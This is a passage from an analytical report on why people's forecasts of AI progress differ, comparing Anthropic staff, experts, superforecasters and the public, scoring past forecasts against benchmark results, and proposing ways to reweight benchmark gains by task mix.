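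People's forecasts for the country are linked to their own jobs, as one would expect if they judge the whole economy by their own tasks. A programmer might expect AI to do 80% of their work, and a nurse might expect it to do 10%. Both would be forecasting the same national unemployment rate, so the difference between their jobs is no reason for their forecasts to differ. If the programmer's forecast is higher, they may be generalising from programming.

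But a person who expects fast progress everywhere would give high answers to both questions without generalising from their own job. A study could separate these explanations by replacing people's forecasts for their own jobs with an outside measure, such as the share of tasks in their occupation that a language model could do in principle. If people in occupations that score high on this measure still forecast higher national unemployment, a general expectation of fast progress would be a less likely explanation.

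### How much task mix can explain

Anthropic's staff largely did not rate AI's present abilities higher than the public did. This is evidence against task mix as an explanation, because staff ratings should have been higher if working on code all day had inflated their view of AI in general.

It doesn't rule out task mix, though. The programmer and the editor in the invented example at the start ended up nearly agreeing about how good AI was, although one had seen it improve about four times as fast as the other. Two groups can likewise agree about AI in August 2026 but make very different forecasts for 2030, because they are extending different recent trends. However, if task mix were the explanation, forecasts should differ by occupation, and the Claude users described in the previous section expected about the same gain over the next year whatever their occupation.

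The answers about time saved are better evidence that task mix matters, because they concern people's own work. AI can save a larger share of the time on long tasks. If writing a prompt and checking the result take two minutes, the same AI could save one person at most half the time on a four-minute email and another person nearly all the time on a four-hour programming job.

Anthropic's engineers give AI many long programming tasks. They now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful output, but few other people have seen anything like this change in their own jobs. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that AI agents at the company now work six times as many hours as its employees.

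Task mix alone could explain the whole gap between 26% and 59%, but only if technical workers answered very differently from everyone else. Suppose that 70% of the staff and 10% of the adults who use AI at work do technical jobs, and that people with the same kind of job answer alike wherever they work. About 76% of technical workers and 21% of everyone else would then have to say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less. If only half of the staff did technical jobs, practically every technical worker would have to give that answer, and task mix alone would no longer be a believable explanation.

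People's forecasts about their own jobs also limit how much task mix can explain. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers did. A group that answered the way the staff did could therefore include at most about a tenth of US workers. Far more than a tenth of US workers have desk jobs, so most desk workers don't share the staff's expectations.

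People in computing and mathematical jobs make up about 4% of US workers. If they had all answered like Anthropic's staff, they would account for only about two of those five percentage points. In that case both groups could be right, because each would be describing its own work. The Nobel question differs because it is about the same achievement for everyone, and hardly anybody in either group makes discoveries of that kind for a living.

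### Access, selection, money and wording

Anthropic's staff can use models that the public can't. According to DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), a machine-written news summary, the report's co-author Peter McCrory says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI.

An 18-month head start would explain only part of the gap. Even if none of the adults expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, the share expecting one by a given date would rise by 39 points as that date moved from 2027 to 2030, or by about 20 points every 18 months. Moving the date another 18 months later would raise the public's share to about 59% at that rate, still far below the staff's 91%.

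Early access should also have made the staff rate present-day AI more highly than the public did. Perhaps the staff had publicly available models in mind when they gave those ratings, so their knowledge of newer models affected only their forecasts.

Self-selection is harder to dismiss, because people who expect fast progress have more reason to join an AI company. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent years at the funder Open Philanthropy, on a team whose early hypotheses were summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Someone with that history may have expected fast progress before seeing any of the company's internal work. Anthropic could measure this effect by asking new employees the same questions on their first day and a year later. If their first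 answers matched those of long-serving staff, working there would explain little of what staff expect.

The staff may also have a financial reason to believe in rapid progress. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) counts "IPO hopefuls" among the factions at a company now worth $1 trillion. Employees who own shares gain if investors expect AI to do most work soon. But staff who wanted to promote the company would also have had a reason to exaggerate what AI can do today, and on that they mostly agreed with the public. DoNews also reports that the staff forecast US unemployment of more than 12% in 2030, against the public's 8%, which would not help promote the company. More plausibly, money makes people too optimistic in their forecasts, which nobody can check yet, while they stay honest about what AI can do now because others can test it.

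Finally, the groups may have read the questions differently. An engineer asked about "a task" may think of a week's programming, while an office manager may think of a single email. "Nobel-level" is vague too. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so after AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, two people who had followed the same news could disagree about whether AI had reached that level.

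Comparing people by occupation would help separate these explanations, since the staff poll covered every department. Anthropic's lawyers and recruiters have early access to its models, chose to work there and may own shares, but much of their work resembles that of lawyers and recruiters elsewhere. If they answered like their counterparts in the public poll, task mix would best explain the gap. If they answered like Anthropic's engineers, the explanation would have to be something the whole company shares. Comparing Anthropic's engineers with programmers at ordinary companies would also keep the type of work roughly constant while changing the employer.

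### Experts and the public in Pew's surveys

Anthropic's staff are an unusual group, but experts and the public also disagree about AI in surveys not run by AI companies. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 US adults, surveyed in August 2024, with about 1,000 AI experts. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of the experts and 17% of the adults thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Only 15% of the experts felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of the adults.

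The size of this gap suggests that insiders can differ sharply from the public even without access to Anthropic's internal models or a financial stake in the company. But Pew asked whether AI would be good for the country, while Anthropic asked mainly what AI would be able to do, and someone can expect rapid progress without expecting it to be good for the country. If DoNews has the figures right, Anthropic's staff expect both faster progress and more unemployment than the public does.

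The public's concern also doesn't mean that people think AI is weak or slow. In a June report by Pew Research Center (2026), majorities said that AI was advancing too quickly. Wiblin's summary of an interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, describes fears that AI will erode basic human abilities and prove impossible to control. A person could fear losing control of AI because they expect it to become very powerful.

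The US public's feelings about AI have changed little while AI has improved and spread. In late June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited, compared with 50% and 10% a year earlier. The margin of error was 1.8 points, so those changes could easily be chance. Meanwhile, the share of adults who had ever used a chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). In that February survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society and 16% expected it to be good, but views of its effect on their own lives were more evenly split, at 31% negative and 23% positive.

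## Past forecasts of AI progress checked against results

Some forecasts about AI were for dates that have now passed, so they can be scored, unlike what Anthropic's staff or the US public expect of 2030, which can't be checked yet. The past forecasts are therefore a better test of whether working close to a field helps or harms a person's judgement of its progress.

If working in a field mainly gives people better information about it, specialists should make the most accurate forecasts about their own field. If people's own tasks skew their judgement, their errors should be larger on questions further from those tasks, and people from different professions should err in different directions.

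### AI and climate forecasts from 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants forecast events related to threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on one of these threats, and others were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics.

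By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

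| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the four results count as yes-or-no events, the experts averaged 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Both groups did worse than if they had always said 50%, but the experts did better than the superforecasters.

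The experts may have known more about AI, or they may have been more optimistic about their own field. The climate questions help separate these explanations. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

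The AI and climate specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields. This made them more accurate about AI, which improved quickly, and less accurate about two climate technologies that didn't. Over all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The AI experts' lead on the four AI questions is weak evidence that closeness to a field improves judgement, since anyone who habitually expected fast progress would have had the same lead.

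Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events or things that change slowly.

An earlier contest is better evidence that AI researchers learn from their errors. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that the superforecasters underestimated it most. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low. Both groups could see the first year's results, so the researchers must have had some other advantage, such as understanding why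 the scores had risen.

### Specialists in biology

A person can be familiar with AI without being familiar with the work it is learning to do, and vice versa. For a study of biosecurity forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 78% of whom had doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. It asked them when AI would match a top team of specialists on a test of solving practical laboratory problems.

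Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* expected AI to reach this level of ability after 2030, but the study reports that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. The biologists misjudged how soon AI would be able to do the work even though they knew it well. Their knowledge may even have misled them. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, people expected AI to struggle with problems that humans find hard, and the biologists knew especially well how hard these problems were. But the superforecasters also expected this level of ability later than it came, so the biologists' expertise can't be the only reason for the error.

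A later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, found errors in the other direction. The study surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a randomised trial whose results were not yet known. In the trial, 153 beginners spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks. All could use the internet, and some could also use AI models from mid-2025. The table shows the share of beginners who completed all three main tasks and the median forecast in two of the surveyed groups.

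| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two results was not statistically significant, so the trial found no sign that AI helped. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from both results and the superforecasters' were closest. But the virologists' main mistake was about human ability rather than AI. They overestimated the result for beginners working without AI by 23 percentage points, and expected AI to add another ten, while the superforecasters expected it to add about eight. Long experience in a laboratory may make the work look easier for a beginner than it is.

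The size of the gaps between the groups is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. The order of the groups is more certain, since Parry and colleagues found the same order in more than 75% of random resamplings of the forecasts. The two biology studies also addressed different questions. AI can answer hard questions about laboratory work without being able to help a beginner complete it. A specialist could therefore both underestimate how well AI answers such questions and overestimate how useful the answers are in practice.

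### AI enthusiasts' forecasts for 2025

The most useful record of forecasts by people close to AI is a survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, which asked readers to predict what would happen by the end of 2025. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through X and its newsletter. Of the respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

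Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The table's last column shows the change the median respondent expected divided by the change that occurred. A figure of 1 is a perfect forecast, and a figure below 1 means the median respondent expected too little change.

| Question | Start | Forecast | Result | Expected ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
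| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |
| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 6.6 |

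On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code a model starts with and 1 is that of human experts.

The errors seem to grow with distance from the respondents' own work. Respondents forecast machine-learning research well and software fairly well, but they predicted less than half the actual growth in revenue and almost seven times the actual growth in public concern. OpenAI raised its ratings of how dangerous its own models are in three areas: cybersecurity, model autonomy, and biological and chemical risks. The median respondent gave the first two increases a 60% and a 65% chance, but wrongly considered the third unlikely, at 30%.

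However, several of these results fit the pattern less well on closer inspection. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right because forecasts that were too low balanced others that were too high. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24% on the benchmark, up from a previous best of 2%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median of those made after it was about 10% above.

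The same announcement raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. Respondents expected a gain of 16 points from that new score, but the actual gain was nine. They therefore expected nearly twice the progress that occurred on the work most familiar to programmers. We would expect this kind of error from people who generalise from recent successes, but this is a single result, and Epoch AI thinks it could be due to chance.

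Cybench fits the task-mix explanation worst, because finding a flaw in a program is much closer to a programmer's work than proving a theorem is. Epoch AI identified two likely causes of the forecasting error from the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote. Some respondents thought the benchmark sounded hard and did not extend its existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract unwelcome attention. This second cause would be a mistake about how companies behave, which more varied experience with AI would not correct. But it can't explain much, because companies would have had the same reason not to raise their own risk ratings, and respondents thought that OpenAI would probably raise two of its ratings.

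Epoch AI attributes the low forecast for the biological rating to respondents' low expectations of how much AI could help non-experts. This fits the idea that people underrate progress far from their own work, but a single event forecast at 30% is weak evidence of error, since three in ten such events should happen. The rating was also OpenAI's decision about its own models, not a measurement of what people could do with them. The trial of beginners in the laboratory found no benefit from AI in mid-2025, but Epoch AI bases its view on GPT-5.2, a later model.

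Revenue was the largest underestimate. Some respondents may have predicted total revenue for the year, when the question was about the yearly rate at the end of it. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, only two clearly made this mistake, and nine clearly did not. The starting figure respondents saw was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure they saw, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given about $21.8 billion. The old number could therefore account for about 40% of the error, but revenue still grew much faster than respondents expected.

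Epoch AI also suggests that people forecast AI's effects on the world less well because good data on them is scarcer. This may explain the errors about public concern, but it hardly explains those about revenue, because respondents had a starting figure and many knew that it had been doubling or tripling each year.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained it, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The revenue forecasts were therefore overconfident as well as too low. Fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable range, and a single surprise can make most people's ranges wrong at once, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well calibrated the group generally is.

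The survey would test the effect of task mix much better if it compared respondents by the kind of work they do, such as whether people who work in computer security forecast Cybench better than people who build websites. The only groups Epoch AI compared were people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later. The first group made higher forecasts, but the two were about equally accurate on the AI research benchmarks.

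Two forecasters can agree about every benchmark and still disagree about AI in general, because they may expect different amounts of progress (Δsᵢ in the formula at the start) on the many tasks that no benchmark covers. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. An important difference between them is how far they think progress on benchmarks carries over to everything else.

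### Forecasts that events soon overtook

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked the same people questions about AI every month. The panel began with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Their pay depends partly on their accuracy, so they have a reason to say what they believe.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score that AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030, five years later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December. The test was small, though, and a reader of that post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved only five of 15 problems, while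 the best earlier models had solved three between them.

The panel has also forecast METR's time horizon, the measure of software task length that Shumer cited. METR's method assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, and β is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, that chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Its 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h when β is 1.

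In April and May 2026, panelists forecast what the best 80% horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3.0 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The increase from 1.5 hours to that figure was more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December.

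Panelists also predicted when AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Horizons had recently been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a horizon of 3.1 hours in May would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2026, so even the superforecasters' median forecast may be more than a year too late.

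Forecasters who know the measure well have made the same mistake. Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR. In January 2026, when the best 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra thought the January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra had started from the long-run trend and adjusted upwards, so unfamiliarity with the trend or with AI can't explain the error.

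METR's figures are uncertain, particularly for the newest models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 3.1 hours could be anything from about 1.3 to 7.1 hours. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving at software than of how capable it is.

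The same proportional increase in task length is harder for AI to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the early trend could have predicted the number of doublings correctly for the wrong reason.

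All of these time-horizon forecasts were about software, so their errors can't show whether people also underestimated AI at other kinds of work. In November, METR added much longer tasks and more tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who doubted that AI would soon be good at such work could have been right about that and still have greatly underestimated its progress on code.

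Some forecasts outside software also already look too slow. In the panel's second survey, in August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved with Claude's help in November 2026.

Superforecasters seem to be catching up with experts. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.39 for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public. Superforecasters had been further off than experts about AI in 2022, but by spring 2026 they expected the eight-hour horizon sooner than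 experts did.

### Differences between professions

The panel's experts include computer scientists who work on AI, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. If people generalised strongly from their own work, the computer scientists and industry staff should have expected faster progress in general than the economists did. They would have seen AI succeed with code and expected similar success in panel topics such as drug discovery and self-driving taxis.

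Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found no pattern of differences between professions' forecasts in the first three surveys. As *Introducing LEAP* reports, they compared every pair of professions on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The excess could come from a few small real differences, or from one unusual group affecting several comparisons at once.

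The lack of a pattern is evidence against a strong effect of profession, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one. In the second survey, for example, 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers took part, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). With 60 people in each of two groups, a comparison of averages has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if the difference is at least half a standard deviation:

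2.8 × √(1/60 + 1/60) ≈ 0.51

Smaller differences would often go unnoticed on any one question, though a consistent difference should still show up over dozens of questions. Even if two equally large professions differed by half a standard deviation, profession would account for only about 6% of the variation among their members' forecasts, and the rest would be disagreement within each profession.

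There is plenty of that disagreement. The top quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and the bottom quarter less than 30%. Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between people. Most questions let forecasters give a range as well as a central estimate, which makes it possible to split the variation in two:

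total variation = average uncertainty within each person's forecast + variation between people's central forecasts

Uncertainty within each person's forecast accounted for 49% of the total and disagreement between people for 51%. If profession explained as much as 6% of the disagreement, it would account for about 3% of the total. Experts' professions therefore explain very little of their disagreement about AI.

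But job titles are a poor measure of task mix, as they were for Claude's users. The researchers sorted people by their main employer or institution, not by what they used AI for. An economist who has an agent write statistical code all week has seen much the same progress as a software engineer.

The four professions are also unusually alike. Murphy and colleagues chose economists partly for their work on AI and technology, and the policy researchers came from organisations such as Epoch AI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. People already invited could recommend others. All the experts follow AI closely, and a panel of nurses, illustrators, lawyers and programmers would have varied far more in how they experience it.

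The researchers also gave panelists historical figures and other background for each question. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey. Someone with a trend line, time to think and money at stake has less need to rely on what AI did for them last week. The result therefore suggests that experts can avoid a large professional bias under good conditions, but it doesn't show that they avoid it in conversation or on X.

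The panel also provides little evidence about the companies that build the strongest models, because only 20 of its 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if all 20 expected faster progress than everyone else in the industry group, the group's median would only be at about the 68th percentile of the other 56 respondents. If forecasts followed a bell curve, that would be a shift of a little under half a standard deviation, which a comparison of this size could easily miss. So the panel's results don't contradict the very high expectations of Anthropic's staff.

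The public expected less progress than experts as a whole in 71% of the forecasts that *Introducing LEAP* compares, and more in 21%. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Task mix could explain this difference, because most of the public see much less of AI's best work than the experts do. But the experts also have more technical knowledge and read more about AI, and they may have entered the field because they already expected a lot from it.

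The institute could measure the effect of task mix directly by asking panelists what they had used AI for in the past month and which models they had used. It could then compare an economist who codes with a computer scientist who codes, and each of them with colleagues who rarely code. If the two coders made similar forecasts and their colleagues made lower ones, tasks would matter more to the forecasts than profession.

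### The panel's three scenarios

One of the panel's first questions came closest to asking about AI progress in general. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own.

The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave the "rapid" scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that these were not simple probabilities. The question offered only three choices, so a forecaster could choose "rapid" as the closest match without expecting all of it to happen. And the panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, rather than how likely each one was.

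When forecasters predict what percentage of a panel will call AI progress rapid, their answers alone don't show what they believe. Suppose one forecaster is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. The first would answer 23%. The second might also answer 23%, the average over both possibilities, or 0%, the more likely outcome.

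The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording. It now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to judge the world closest to the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't affect the panel's other forecasts, such as those about benchmark scores, which have definite numerical answers.

Critics also thought that the slow scenario was too ambitious. In it, AI does roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Yet Murphy and colleagues summarised it as progress levelling off close to what AI could already do. People who disagree about what AI can do now could therefore choose the same scenario while expecting very different amounts of progress.

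The scenarios also combine abilities that may improve at different speeds. AI could reach the rapid scenario in programming, the moderate one in fiction and the slow one in housework. In such cases, panelists were instructed to pick the scenario that fitted best overall, but they had to decide for themselves how much each ability should count. Two panelists who made identical forecasts for all three abilities could still choose different scenarios if one of them thought mostly about programming.

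## Ways to correct for one's own task mix

Like those panelists, anyone who makes a general claim about AI progress has to decide how much each kind of task should count, though most people do it without noticing. The corrections below start with that decision, because the rest can't work until a person knows what to compare their own tasks with.

### Choosing a reference mix

No reference mix is neutral. The table uses the best scores Epoch AI lists for four benchmarks in late 2024 and at the end of 2025. The weights are invented, but each set is a reasonable guess at what matters for paid desk work, AI research, or the harm AI could help someone do.

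| Benchmark | Late 2024 | End of 2025 | Gain in points | Paid work | AI research | Dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 80.9% | 25.9 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 82% | 47.0 | 5% | 0% | 80% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 72.6% | 48.1 | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40.7% | 38.7 | 5% | 40% | 0% |
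| **Weighted gain** | | | | **43.1** | **33.2** | **45.0** |

Equal weights would give 39.9 points, but weighting tasks equally is also a choice. The starting date also matters. If the year had begun a few weeks later, after OpenAI announced o3's scores, the gain for AI research would have been 16.1 points instead of 33.2.

People can also measure the shares by number of tasks or by hours. If someone answers 50 emails in two minutes each and then spends five hours on a report, emails make up 98% of their tasks but only a quarter of their time. Hours are the better measure for a claim about how much work AI could take over.

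Some professions have ready-made weights. Artificial Analysis runs each test separately, then weights the results by how often a field's real tasks call for each ability, according to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. Its test of completing workflows across business software counts for 35% of the index for strategy and operations, 5% of the legal index and none of the economics index. If a new model gained 20 points on that test and nothing on the others, the strategy index would rise by seven points, the legal index by one and the economics index not at all. A lawyer can use the legal index without working out any weights, but because the index counts how often tasks occur, it may give too much weight to frequent tasks such as emails.

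An average is the wrong summary for some purposes. Coey (2026) argues in *On Jaggedness* that AI's best performance matters most when one success is enough, as with a proof that a computer can check, and its worst performance matters most when one failure could be catastrophic. People who judge AI by its best results therefore see fast progress, while those who judge it by its worst see slow progress because every model so far makes basic mistakes at something.

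Coey also models a job as a chain of steps that all have to succeed. Suppose a person succeeds at each of three steps 80% of the time, and AI succeeds at them 95%, 95% and 20% of the time. The person alone finishes 51% of jobs and AI alone finishes 18%, but if AI does the first two steps and the person does the third, they finish 72%. If AI then improves from 20% to 60% at the third step, it finishes 54% of jobs alone, three times as many as before. A firm that splits the job this way would see no progress, because a person still does the third step and the firm still finishes 72% of jobs.

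### Reweighting with test results

Once a person has chosen a reference mix, they can list how many hours they used AI for each kind of work over a couple of weeks, and find a test for each kind of work in the reference mix. They can then use the pace formula from the start of this report to calculate one figure for their own mix and another for the reference mix.

This example uses an invented designer who uses AI mostly for design, video and 3D projects. The project scores come from the Remote Labor Index, as the Center for AI Safety reports them, and the 2026 software score comes from Digital Applied (2026). The image scores are the ClockBench results mentioned at the start. Because the tests cover periods of different lengths, the table shows the average gain per month.

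| Kind of work | 2025 score | 2026 score | Points per month | Designer's share | Reference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects | 2.5% (October) | 15.8% (July) | 1.48 | 85% | 40% |
| Reading images | 13.3% (September) | 66.7% (September) | 4.45 | 10% | 30% |
| Software | 80.9% (December) | 95.0% (June) | 2.35 | 5% | 30% |

The designer's own mix gives 1.8 points a month and the reference mix gives 2.6, so a designer who generalised from their own work would underestimate the pace by about 30%.

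Most of that difference comes from the clocks, which are a very narrow stand-in for reading plans and charts. If AI had improved at reading images only as fast as at the projects, the two figures would have been 1.5 and 1.7. Even tests of the same skill can give different results. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both measure whether AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that scores rose from 78.5% to 100% on ExploitBench and from 30.3% to 42.4% on ExploitGym between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Using two tests for each kind of work and giving the range is safer.

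The answer can also change within months. The best score on the freelance projects rose from 15.8% in July 2026 to 41.3% in November, or more than six points a month. Over that period the designer may well have seen faster progress than the reference mix would show.

### Unequal points

Adding up points from different benchmarks wrongly treats them as equal. In the designer's table, software gained 14.1 points and the freelance projects gained 13.3. But the software gain removed about three quarters of the remaining failures, while AI still failed at 84% of the projects.

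Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes one way around this. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with ability. Rearranging the formula gives:

α(C − D) = ln(score / (1 − score))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of success. It turns equal gains in ability on one benchmark into equal steps, whether the score starts near 2% or near 50%. Measured in log-odds, the 2025 gains were 1.24 for software, 2.14 for security, 2.10 for using a computer and 3.52 for mathematics. The three invented reference mixes then give these results:

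| Reference mix | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 43.1 | 2.00 |
| AI research | 33.2 | 2.24 |
| Dangerous abilities | 45.0 | 2.04 |

AI research goes from the slowest of the three to the fastest, with the same scores and weights. Log-odds are not a perfect unit either, because α differs between benchmarks. Small differences between reweighted figures are therefore not worth arguing about.

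Epoch AI estimates α and D for each benchmark, and publishes versions of its general index for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. It rescales these versions to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can show whether a particular model is unusually good at, say, mathematics, but not whether AI is progressing faster in one field than in another.

Task length is another possible unit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates, for several fields, how long a task takes a person if AI can complete it half the time. In software, science questions and mathematics contests, the best models managed tasks of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and that length doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen, the length was 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. For Tesla's self-driving system, it took about 20 months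 to double.

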